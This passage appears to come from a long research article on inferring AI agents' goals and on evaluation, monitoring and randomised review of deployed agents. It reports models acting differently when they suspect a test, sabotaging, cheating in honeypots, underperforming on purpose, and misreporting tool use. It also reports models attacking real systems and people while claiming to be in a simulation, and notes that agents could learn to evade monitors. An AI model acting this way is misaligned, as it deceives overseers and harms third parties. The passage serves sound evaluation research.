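Both agents test every time, so their logs look the same. Agent A tests because it cares more about bugs, and agent B because it overestimates the chance of one, so their behaviour differs once they learn the true chance.

Even an observer who knows an agent's beliefs may be unable to work out its goals. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites results from this field showing that demonstrations and comparisons identify rewards only up to equivalence classes, which are sets of reward functions that fit the data equally well.

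Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, would not change any choice in any environment. Other ambiguities matter when the environment changes. Suppose a robot always presses the left of two buttons, which takes it to the kitchen. A reward for pressing the left button and a reward for being in the kitchen explain this equally well, but they lead to different choices if someone swaps the buttons' wiring.

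In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that every policy maximises some utility function, such as one that rewards exactly what the agent does. Explaining behaviour by goals is therefore informative only if some goals are ruled out. They consider only utilities that depend on chosen outcomes rather than on the agent's own actions, and measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does.

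In one example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. If we assume that the mouse wants the cheese but sometimes errs, the best prediction of its behaviour has an average log-probability of −0.50 per move. A 50/50 prediction has −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69.

This lets researchers test a proposed goal against records, but not find one that nobody thought of. A mouse that cared only about something unmeasured could score low. A mouse that always fled the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure treats avoiding a thing as just as goal-directed as seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the measure depends on the situations in the records. A false goal may predict behaviour well in those situations because it correlates with the true one.

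### Bounds on behaviour elsewhere

The last step of the argument is too strong if it means that records reveal nothing about behaviour in new situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much they do reveal. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model that would explain its choices, without claiming that the agent literally contains one. Their main results rest on these assumptions:

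- In the environment where the observer recorded it, the agent has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding.
- The agent maximises expected utility according to its beliefs.
- The records include that utility, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The agent has tried every decision often enough for the observer to know its effects in that environment.

These assumptions favour the observer, who knows the agent's goal and has no problem with overlap. The observer still does not know what the agent believes about environments that neither has seen.

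Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments. In the records, 40% of patients have good blood pressure whichever treatment they get. All of these patients get well with treatment 1, but only half of them with treatment 0. The system then moves to a clinic where every patient also takes a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure. The records do not reveal how the other 60% would do with that drug, so the agent could believe anything about them:

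| Treatment | Share of all patients who have good blood pressure and get well | Share whose result with the second drug is unknown | Success rate the agent might expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 60% | 20% to 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 40% to 100% |

In the agent's view, the advantage of treatment 1 could be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points, so the observer cannot rule out either choice, even though treatment 1 worked twice as well for the patients with good blood pressure. The calculation is like the one for the widest ranges for patching and rewriting in the coding agent's log, but it applies to the agent's beliefs.

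The bounds are sometimes tighter. Suppose the recovery rates were the same, but more than two thirds of patients in the records had good blood pressure. The lowest possible value for treatment 1 would then exceed the highest for treatment 0, and the observer could be sure that the agent would choose treatment 1. Records from several environments narrow the bounds further.

However, Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent knows that something has changed but not how, no record of its behaviour, however long, rules out any decision. They also prove that one cannot tell from an agent's behaviour whether it believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have had the same result if they had belonged to another group.

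Relaxing the assumptions widens the bounds. If the agent's beliefs about the original environment can be slightly wrong, with probabilities off by up to 0.1 in total, the lower bound falls from −40 to −55. If instead the agent pursues its own measure of health, which is positive at least 90% of the time when the recorded measure is, the lower bound is −64. If nothing connects the agent's goal to the recorded measure, the records have no predictive value.

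This work is theoretical, and the medical system is an invented example. The bounds also cover the worst case, so an observer who cannot rule out a decision may still have good reason to think it unlikely, for instance because similar agents never made it.

In one test, Déletang and colleagues used such background knowledge to infer an unknown agent's preference from a single choice. They assumed that the agent was equally likely to prefer red or green pills. After seeing it take one red pill, they could conclude with 99.6% probability that it preferred red. They could be this confident because they had allowed for only two kinds of agent and had trained an example of each.

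### Experiments on the agent's surroundings

An observer who can change the environment can learn much more. Déletang and colleagues tested this in six simple grid worlds, using small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning rather than language models.

In one of these worlds, an agent walks down a corridor and turns left or right to reach a pill. The floor is grass or sand, and in the ordinary version the floor type always indicates which side the pill is on. One agent trained only in this version, and the other trained with every combination of floor and pill position. When the pill was on the left, both went left 99.6% of the time.

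The researchers then moved the pill without changing the floor to match. The agent trained on all combinations still found a pill on the left 99.6% of the time, but the other agent, which had learned to follow the floor, did so only 53.6% of the time. More records of the ordinary maze could not have revealed this, because the floor there always matched the pill's position.

In another test, this one of memory, agents saw a cue at the start of a wide corridor and had to turn left or right at the far end, where the cue was out of sight. One agent had internal memory and the other had none, yet both chose correctly at least 97% of the time. The agent without memory walked along the left or right wall depending on the cue, so its position stored the information. When the researchers pushed the agents to the opposite wall, the one with memory still chose correctly 99.6% of the time. The one without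 memory chose correctly 11% of the time after one cue and less than 1% after the other.

In a third test, two agents step left or right at the same moment. One, the leader, chooses at random, and the other copies it about 90% of the time. Their joint movements follow the same distribution whichever agent leads, so watching them leaves each agent with a 50% probability of being the leader. Forcing the red agent to step left provides evidence about which one leads. The probability that the blue agent is the leader rises to 82% if it then steps right and falls to 36% if it steps left.

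The analyst has to guess what to change. In the maze, a person can easily see that the floor might matter, but a coding agent could be relying on any of thousands of features of its context. Déletang and colleagues expect their method to apply to language models, though they think finding the right hypotheses and interventions may be harder there.

### Would it adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds this kind of experiment into the definition of an agent. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

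Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse chooses a side and reaches it 75% of the time, but otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, choosing right gets the cheese only 30% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left once it has had enough trials to notice the change, while a mouse that simply likes going right will keep choosing right.

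A further experiment distinguishes ends from means. The experimenters make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of its final position. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Likewise, they generally count reinforcement learning as an agent, but not the fixed policy it produces. The thermostat would pass Powers's test, however, because it holds the temperature steady against disturbances.

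A language model with fixed weights is harder to classify, because it can respond to new text in its context. A coding agent might read that a command now deletes files instead of listing them, and stop using it. That looks like adaptation, although no weights have changed.

Kenton and colleagues also give a procedure that finds the agents in a system and what they are trying to achieve. It changes one causal mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks which decision rules respond. They prove that the procedure gives the right answer if, among other things, agents respond optimally to every change and the experimenter can set each mechanism at will. Few real systems would meet those conditions, and the paper illustrates the procedure only with worked examples.

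MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, criticise the procedure because its result depends on how the analyst draws the causal model. The analyst must label some variables as mechanisms, but the procedure doesn't define what a mechanism is. For the same mouse, it finds an agent if the diagram includes mechanisms, but not if the diagram leaves them out. Their own measure avoids this problem, but it uses only the situations in the records. They suggest that applying it to the results of interventions might help separate true goals from false ones.

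### Telling biased users from unbiased ones

Biechy and colleagues studied a case where the observer is an AI system and the subject is its user. In their simulations, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with its own success rate, and learns from the results by Thompson sampling. Some users misperceive their results. The observer sees the choices but not the results, and tries to tell which users are biased.

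With a static bias, a user sees a real success as a success with probability p, and a failure as a success with probability q. An option with a true success rate s then seems to succeed at a rate of

p·s + q·(1 − s)

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.15, options that really succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time seem to the user to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really had the second set of rates would behave in exactly the same way, so no analysis of the choices can separate the two users. Statistical classifiers given up to 800 choices per user were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. An observer who could also see the true results could tell the two users apart.

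The more confident users with confirmation bias are in an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. The observer detects these users by making an option fail every time. Unbiased users soon give it up, while biased ones keep choosing it. The observer reached 95% accuracy after 16 rounds when it also dictated the user's choices, and after 27 rounds when users chose freely.

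The 50% and the 16 to 27 rounds therefore come from different biases, so they do not show that intervention solved the problem on which passive observation had failed. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether passive observation can detect confirmation bias. They also prove that forced failures do not help with a static bias if users never mistake a failure for a success, because both kinds of user then recognise every forced failure and react in the same way. To distinguish two candidates, an intervention has to change something to which they would react differently.

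They also tested a small language model, Qwen3-4B. When it passively observed users with a static bias, it was right 49% to 51% of the time. When it looked for confirmation bias with the help of forced failures and dictated choices, its yes-or-no verdicts were right up to 68% of the time. Its confidence scores were more informative. At best, a biased user got a higher score than an unbiased one 92% of the time.

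The model showed signs of a similar bias when it played the user. After reading about an option's good track record, it reported failures as successes in up to 35% of cases, but it never misreported a success.

Biechy and colleagues warn that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users. They want a strict ban on fabricating outcomes, and say that safe tests on people need consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that can be checked. Developers can subject an AI agent to forced failures much more freely. But the method assumes the subject believes the forced failures are ordinary ones, and an agent that suspects a test may react to the test instead of the failures.

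## Tests that the agent recognises as tests

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. For the analyst, it is a hidden state that the test helps produce and that can influence the model's actions without appearing in the log.

```
test or real use ---> belief that this is a test ---> action
                                 ^                      ^
                                 |                      |
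                                 +-------- task --------+
```

Suppose a coding agent breaks a security rule in 0.1% of runs when it believes it is in a test, and in 2% of runs otherwise. It believes so in 95% of test runs and 10% of real ones. The rates of violation are then

tests: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.2%

real use: 0.10 × 0.1% + 0.90 × 2% ≈ 1.8%

A developer who runs 10,000 tests would get a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11% to 0.28%, and more tests would only narrow it around 0.2%. An agent that broke the rule 0.2% of the time everywhere would produce the same test results, so this is another case where the same observed behaviour can have different causes.

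Let p and q be the shares of test runs and real runs in which the agent believes it is in a test. Let m be its violation rate when it believes this, and n its rate when it doesn't. Then

real rate − test rate = (p − q) · (n − m)

The gap disappears if either factor is zero. A model that constantly suspects tests but behaves the same regardless has no gap, and neither does one that would behave differently but cannot tell tests from real use. Counting how often a model suspects a test can measure at most the first factor. Measuring the second requires an experiment that changes whether the model believes it is being tested. The formula also assumes that m and n are the same in tests and in real use, which may be false for other reasons.

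The gap can have either sign. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences. If m were 2% and n were 0.1%, tests would show 1.9% and real use 0.3%.

Test recognition also makes comparisons between models less reliable. A second agent with the same m and n that suspected only 80% of tests would break the rule in 0.48% of test runs and look more than twice as bad as the first. In sabotage tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively continued sabotage 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7 may be less inclined to sabotage, or better at spotting tests. AISI advises caution about these results, partly because evaluation awareness is increasing.

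### Why unsuspecting runs are not enough

Throwing out every test run in which the agent was suspicious gives an estimate that is right on average but imprecise. In the example, this leaves 500 of 10,000 runs, with about 10 violations, and the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 3.7%. With 1,000 tests, only 50 runs are left, and the chance that they contain no violations is 36%.

The runs that remain may also involve different tasks from those in real use. Suppose that 10% of the unsuspecting runs in real use are high-stakes tasks, such as changing a live payment system, and that the agent breaks the rule in 11% of those and 1% of the rest. The average is 2%, as before. If every high-stakes test makes the agent suspect a test, the unsuspecting test runs are all routine, and the agent breaks the rule in only 1% of them. We can't adjust for the type of task, which is the confounder here,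 because none of the unsuspecting test runs involves a high-stakes task.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) gives a reason to expect this pattern. Many of the risks that evaluators test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models. A model that knows roughly how people use it could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it is being tested.

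Finally, the analyst has to know in which runs the agent did not suspect a test. Suppose the agent is suspicious in 9,500 of 10,000 test runs and says so in 80% of those. Of the 2,400 runs that contain no mention of a test, the agent was still suspicious in 1,900. The violation rate in these silent runs is about 0.5%, a quarter of the true rate for runs without suspicion. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats voiced suspicion as only a lower bound for this reason, and because outside researchers often see only part of a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

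*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that asking the model afterwards whether it recognised the test doesn't reveal whether it did so while working on the original prompt.

### How often models suspect a test

In one of AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, a result that accompanies AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same findings. These results are evidence only of awareness, and even for that the 96% is hard to interpret, because a model can consider the possibility of a test and reject it. Without a matching figure for real use, the 96% also does not give p − q.

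Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety document released with the model, gives a narrower figure, 43%. This is the share of automated audit transcripts in which readouts of the model's internal states linked its sense of being in a test to a concrete choice. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counting as a link. The share was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

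A judge who reads a transcript cannot see what the model would have done if it had not believed it was being tested, so the 43% is weaker evidence that awareness affects behaviour than it first appears. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the effect's size, or even its direction.

To estimate p − q, researchers have to measure awareness in tests and in real use by the same method. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using three measures:

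| Measure | Alignment tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate copy of the model, shown the transcript, labels it a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about who is overseeing or grading it | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

Tests and real use clearly differ on all three measures, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the measure. The first row would make p − q about 0.94, and the second at most 0.27. The first row measures what a model can detect when someone asks it to look, and the detector relied largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The second row misses any suspicion that the model didn't write down.

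Internal measurements are similarly ambiguous. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activations of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the best probe for each model would rank the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time. But a probe may be detecting the prompt's format rather than anything like a belief. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

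### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

The simplest experiment on n − m is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this in a honeypot, a scenario that offers a tempting opportunity to misbehave, by adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

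For Fable 5.2, this is direct evidence that information about a test changes behaviour. The effect of the belief could be larger than measured, because the model may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line. If it did in half of them, and behaved in those as it did when told, its cheating rate in the other half must have been 61%. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and compared the two versions of the prompt in a single environment.

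OpenAI researchers got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use also most often expressed a wrong idea of what the test was about.

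If this is right, a single yes-or-no belief is too crude. A model may ignore a warning if it interprets the test as a measure of speed, but act on the same warning if it interprets the test as a measure of safety. The formula would then need a separate violation rate for each way the model might interpret the test.

The lack of an effect from mentioning the evaluation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the message can only raise suspicion in runs where the agent didn't already suspect a test. In the invented example, the message would raise the share of suspicious runs from 95% to 100% and lower the violation rate from 0.2% to 0.1%. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 25,000 runs with the message and 25,000 without, even though suspicion makes violations twenty times rarer.

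An experiment can avoid this problem by removing the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Researchers typically run the model on prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like ordinary use, then find the average difference in its internal activations. They subtract this difference from the activations while the model works on a new task, which is called steering. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported steering the model against voicing awareness that it was being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* recounts that this made misaligned actions in honeypots more likely in some cases.

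That is evidence that awareness changes behaviour, as long as steering affects the action only through the model's belief that it is being tested, as an instrument for that belief must. Prompts that look like tests may also look more dangerous than ordinary ones, so subtracting the difference could make the model less cautious as well as less suspicious. Steering by the same amount in random directions would show whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect, but not whether the effect came from reduced suspicion or reduced caution.

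One check is to steer a model whose reaction to tests is already known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to write type hints (optional notes in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering it towards deployment reduced the type hints. So the method can work, though a deliberately trained habit may be easier to switch off than one that arose by itself.

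Other researchers edit the model's written reasoning. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims) in which explicit reasoning about being tested could reduce a model's covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompts that led models to underperform deliberately. In 2,402 of 2,419 cases, the model reasoned explicitly about the evaluation, and replacing that reasoning with a clean version restored correct answers. However, the replaced text could include the model's plan to answer wrongly as well as its thoughts about being tested, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of awareness. It also provides little evidence about models that have not been prompted this way.

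Some studies find that awareness matters little. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and work by Knecht and colleagues in which voiced awareness had a limited effect on behaviour. These results suggest that awareness does not make every test worthless, but they do not rule out an effect on rare violations. If a model broke a rule in 0.05% of runs when it suspected a test and 0.5% otherwise, the gap would be less than half a percentage point, but suspicion would still make violations ten times rarer. The two versions of Fable also suggest that a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

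### When the belief is wrong

Models can also believe they are in a simulation when their actions have real effects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

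In a separate incident in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with AISI's test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

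This makes it doubtful that the belief always caused the attacks. In some runs it may have been a justification for something the model would have done anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The experts AISI interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether evidence from honeypots is meaningful.

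### Making tests more like real use

Evaluators can also try to reduce p by making tests harder to recognise. AISI has built a tool, based on the open-source program Petri, that simulates realistic deployment environments. But a modest reduction is not enough. If the agent in the example suspected 50% of tests instead of 95%, its violation rate in tests would be 1.05%, still well below the 1.8% in real use. For the test rate to come within 10% of the real rate, p would have to fall below about 20%.

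The AISI case study distinguishes suspicion that comes from the task from suspicion that comes from details of the environment, such as file names or missing history. To tell them apart, the researchers collected real tasks in real environments from AISI's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A more realistic environment reduces only the second kind of suspicion, because a task that no one would give a model outside a test is a reason for suspicion even in a perfect copy of a real environment.

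Williams and colleagues built their tests from conversations that users had had with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. All three measures of awareness in these simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations.

The researchers could also check the predictions after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, and for GPT-5.4 the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulations predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. The researchers also compared the simulations with a conventional test made of prompts that had caused trouble before. On the types that both methods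 covered, the simulations were right 92% of the time and the conventional test 54%.

For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each type of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2.

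That 21-fold error is larger than the ninefold gap in the invented example and has the same sign, but awareness does not seem to be the cause. Williams and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences between the software used in the simulation and in the real product, and estimate that without them the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A gap between tests and deployment is therefore not enough to show that awareness changes behaviour. The better forecasts may not be due to lower awareness either, because the conventional tests also used unusually difficult prompts.

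Tests built from old conversations can cover only what people have already asked a model to do, so they may miss dangers that come with a new ability or tool. They are also poor at finding rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

Agents are also harder to test because their actions change files and other systems, so letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the responses to the agent's commands. When the simulator had only basic information, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original run, a copy of the code, past responses and read-only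 network access. The result was shown only for the kinds of session given to the simulator, which all came from OpenAI's own staff.

Outside evaluators rarely have such records. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The researchers tested this only on chat, so we don't yet know whether public records could also serve as a substitute when evaluating agents.

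## Monitoring deployed agents and randomising interventions

Records of real use avoid the problem of tests that the agent recognises, and a company with a popular agent has millions of them. But nobody designed them as an experiment. Users, agents, routers and reviewers all make choices that affect what the log contains, and each choice distorts a different comparison:

| Who chooses | What the choice depends on | Comparison it distorts |
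| --- | --- | --- |
| User, deciding what to delegate | how much the agent is likely to help | work done with the agent and without it |
| Agent, deciding when to ask for help | how hard or unclear the task looks | runs with and without a question |
| Router, deciding which model gets a query | how hard the query looks | larger and smaller models |
| Reviewer, deciding when to step in | how risky the action looks | actions with and without a review |

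### Tasks that never reach the log

Users' choices can undermine even a randomised experiment, as METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in its own work. METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks in advance, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). A second experiment began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment (from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more).

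METR considers the newer figures unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, partly for the same reason and probably also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and saves no time on the other half. If the developer submits only the other half, even a perfectly run experiment will find no effect. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the speed-up.

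Some selection also happened after tasks were randomly assigned. Several developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. If developers mostly gave up on the long tasks, working without AI would look faster than it is.

METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers don't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or none. That would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part.

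### Help goes where the trouble is

Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Runs in which it asked a question could therefore fail more often than other runs even if every question helped.

The same log can make human oversight look better or worse than it is. Among tool calls that developers made through Anthropic's public interface, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Comparing calls with and without a human would overstate the benefit of oversight, because supervised calls more often come from easier tasks. Interruptions, however, will look harmful because many interrupted runs were already going badly. Users often interrupt Claude Code to correct it or supply missing context (32%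 of interruptions), or because it is slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Yet the share of turns they interrupt also rises, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. It adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would raise the interruption rate even if they supervised the same way.

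### The router's log

The router that Frauen and colleagues describe, which sends hard queries to a larger model, can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 60% of queries are easy, and the router sends 95% of easy queries to the smaller model and 95% of hard ones to the larger. These are the success rates:

| Queries | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 90% | 95% |
| Hard | 40% | 70% |
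| All queries in the log | 88% | 72% |
| All queries, if one model got every one | 70% | 85% |

A company that trusted the third row would drop the better model. Importance weighting gives the last row. Routers are easier to correct for than users because the company can record the router's probabilities. But the correction needs overlap, which here comes from the 5% of exceptions.

Frauen and colleagues add that a log may contain outcomes for only some answers, and that a biased judge may have produced those outcomes. For example, if an AI judge prefers long answers, the logged outcomes will be biased towards whichever model writes longer ones.

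### Reviews and missing outcomes

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an alternative in which a classifier checks each tool call for potentially destructive actions, such as mass deletion of files. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means flagged calls differ from unflagged ones before anyone reviews them. If the system blocks a flagged call, the log also doesn't record whether the call would have done harm, so the developer can't count false alarms.

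Outcome data can be missing because users leave. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, studied 8,537 turns of conversation with a business-analysis agent that their own team runs. They warn that the users the agent silently fails are the first to leave, so a lack of complaints doesn't mean the agent is succeeding.

Returning users are not necessarily satisfied either. The share returning within seven days was 79.1% after a failure and 60.4% after a success, apparently because people came back to retry the same request. Without those repeats, the figures were 47.5% and 55.7%, a difference that could be chance. Ren and Ahn also had to remove 16.1% of the raw turns, which came from an internal test account and clicks on suggested prompts. Many of the suggested prompts led to stored reports, which almost never failed and so made the agent look more reliable.

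### Monitors that change what they predict

People act on a monitor's alarms, and their actions change the data on which developers train the next version. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) credits the study of such loops, called performative prediction, to Perdomo and colleagues (2020). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, for example, that doctors may predict an illness in order to prevent it, and if they succeed, the prediction turns out wrong.

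Suppose 40% of a certain kind of command would cause damage if nobody reviewed it. A monitor gives these commands a risk score s, reviewers check a share s of them, and every check prevents the damage. The damage rate is then

0.4 × (1 − s)

A monitor trained on unreviewed commands gives a score of 40%, and the reviews this prompts reduce the damage rate to 24%. Retrained on the new data, the monitor gives a score of 24%, so reviewers check less and the damage rate rises to 30%. After more rounds of retraining, the score and the damage rate both settle at 28.6%. This point is performatively stable, meaning that retraining the monitor on data collected while it is in use no longer changes it.

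The monitor's forecasts are now correct, but only while the current reviews continue. If a manager took 28.6% to be the rate of damage without reviews and stopped the reviews, 40% of the commands would cause damage. The same thing happened to the landlord who capped the heater.

A stable monitor is not necessarily the most accurate one. Let the error be the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for damage and 0 otherwise:

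| Score | Damage rate | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28.6% (stable) | 28.6% | 0.204 |
| 33.3% (lowest error) | 26.7% | 0.200 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.000 |

The score with the lowest error, called performatively optimal, slightly overstates the risk. The overstatement leads to more reviews, which make damage rarer and therefore easier to predict, and this lowers the error by more than the overstatement raises it. The least accurate monitor prevents all the damage, but only by reviewing everything. A developer who ranks monitors by their accuracy after deployment could therefore reject the safest one.

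Retraining may never settle. If reviewers checked three times the share of commands that the score suggests, a score of 40% would lead them to check every command. No damage would occur, the retrained monitor would give a score of zero, reviews would stop, and the damage rate would return to 40%. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, says that retraining converges only under assumptions that limit how the data shift in response to the model.

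The agent can adapt as well. Strategic classification, a special case of performative prediction, covers people who change their behaviour to get a better score from a classifier. An agent trained while a monitor is running could likewise learn to phrase dangerous commands so that the monitor gives them low scores.

A developer can estimate the original 40% while the monitor is running by leaving a random share of commands unreviewed, whatever their score. The random selection is an outside signal, like the coin that moved the heater.

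### A coin toss at every tool call

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, toss such a coin each time an agent proposes a tool call. One of their experiments uses τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated customers' orders by calling tools. When the agent proposes a call, the surrounding software pauses the call, records the history so far and tosses a fair coin. Depending on the result, the call either runs at once or goes to a stronger model, which can approve it, replace it or ask the customer a question.

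Randomising reviews within a run lets the analyst test where they help, which a single coin toss per run could not show. The analyst needs to know only the probability of a review, and does not need access to the agent's weights or internal probabilities.

Sawarni and colleagues estimate three effects. To see why they differ, suppose an agent proposes two order cancellations in each run, both with the same mistake, and reviewing either one is enough to catch it. The agent succeeds in 50% of runs with no review and 80% of runs with at least one.

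| Effect | Comparison | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blip with randomised continuation | reviewing this call or not, while coins decide later reviews | 15 points |
| Blip with no-treatment continuation | reviewing this call or not, with no later reviews | 22.5 points |
| Policy gain | reviewing every cancellation or never reviewing anything | 30 points |

A blip is the effect of a single review at a single point. With randomised continuation, reviewing either call adds 30 points only if the other call isn't reviewed, which happens half the time, so the blip is 15 points. Without later reviews, the blip for the first call is 30 points. The blip for the second call is still 15 on average, because the first call had already been reviewed in half of the recorded runs. The average of the two blips is 22.5 points.

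All three rest on the same four assumptions:

- Each recorded run is what would have happened under the reviews it actually got.
- The choice to review meets the g-formula's condition of sequential exchangeability, which the coin guarantees.
- The records have overlap for every choice the analyst wants to study.
- Reviews in one run do not affect another run.

The blip with randomised continuation needs little else, because a doubly robust estimate with known review probabilities is unbiased.

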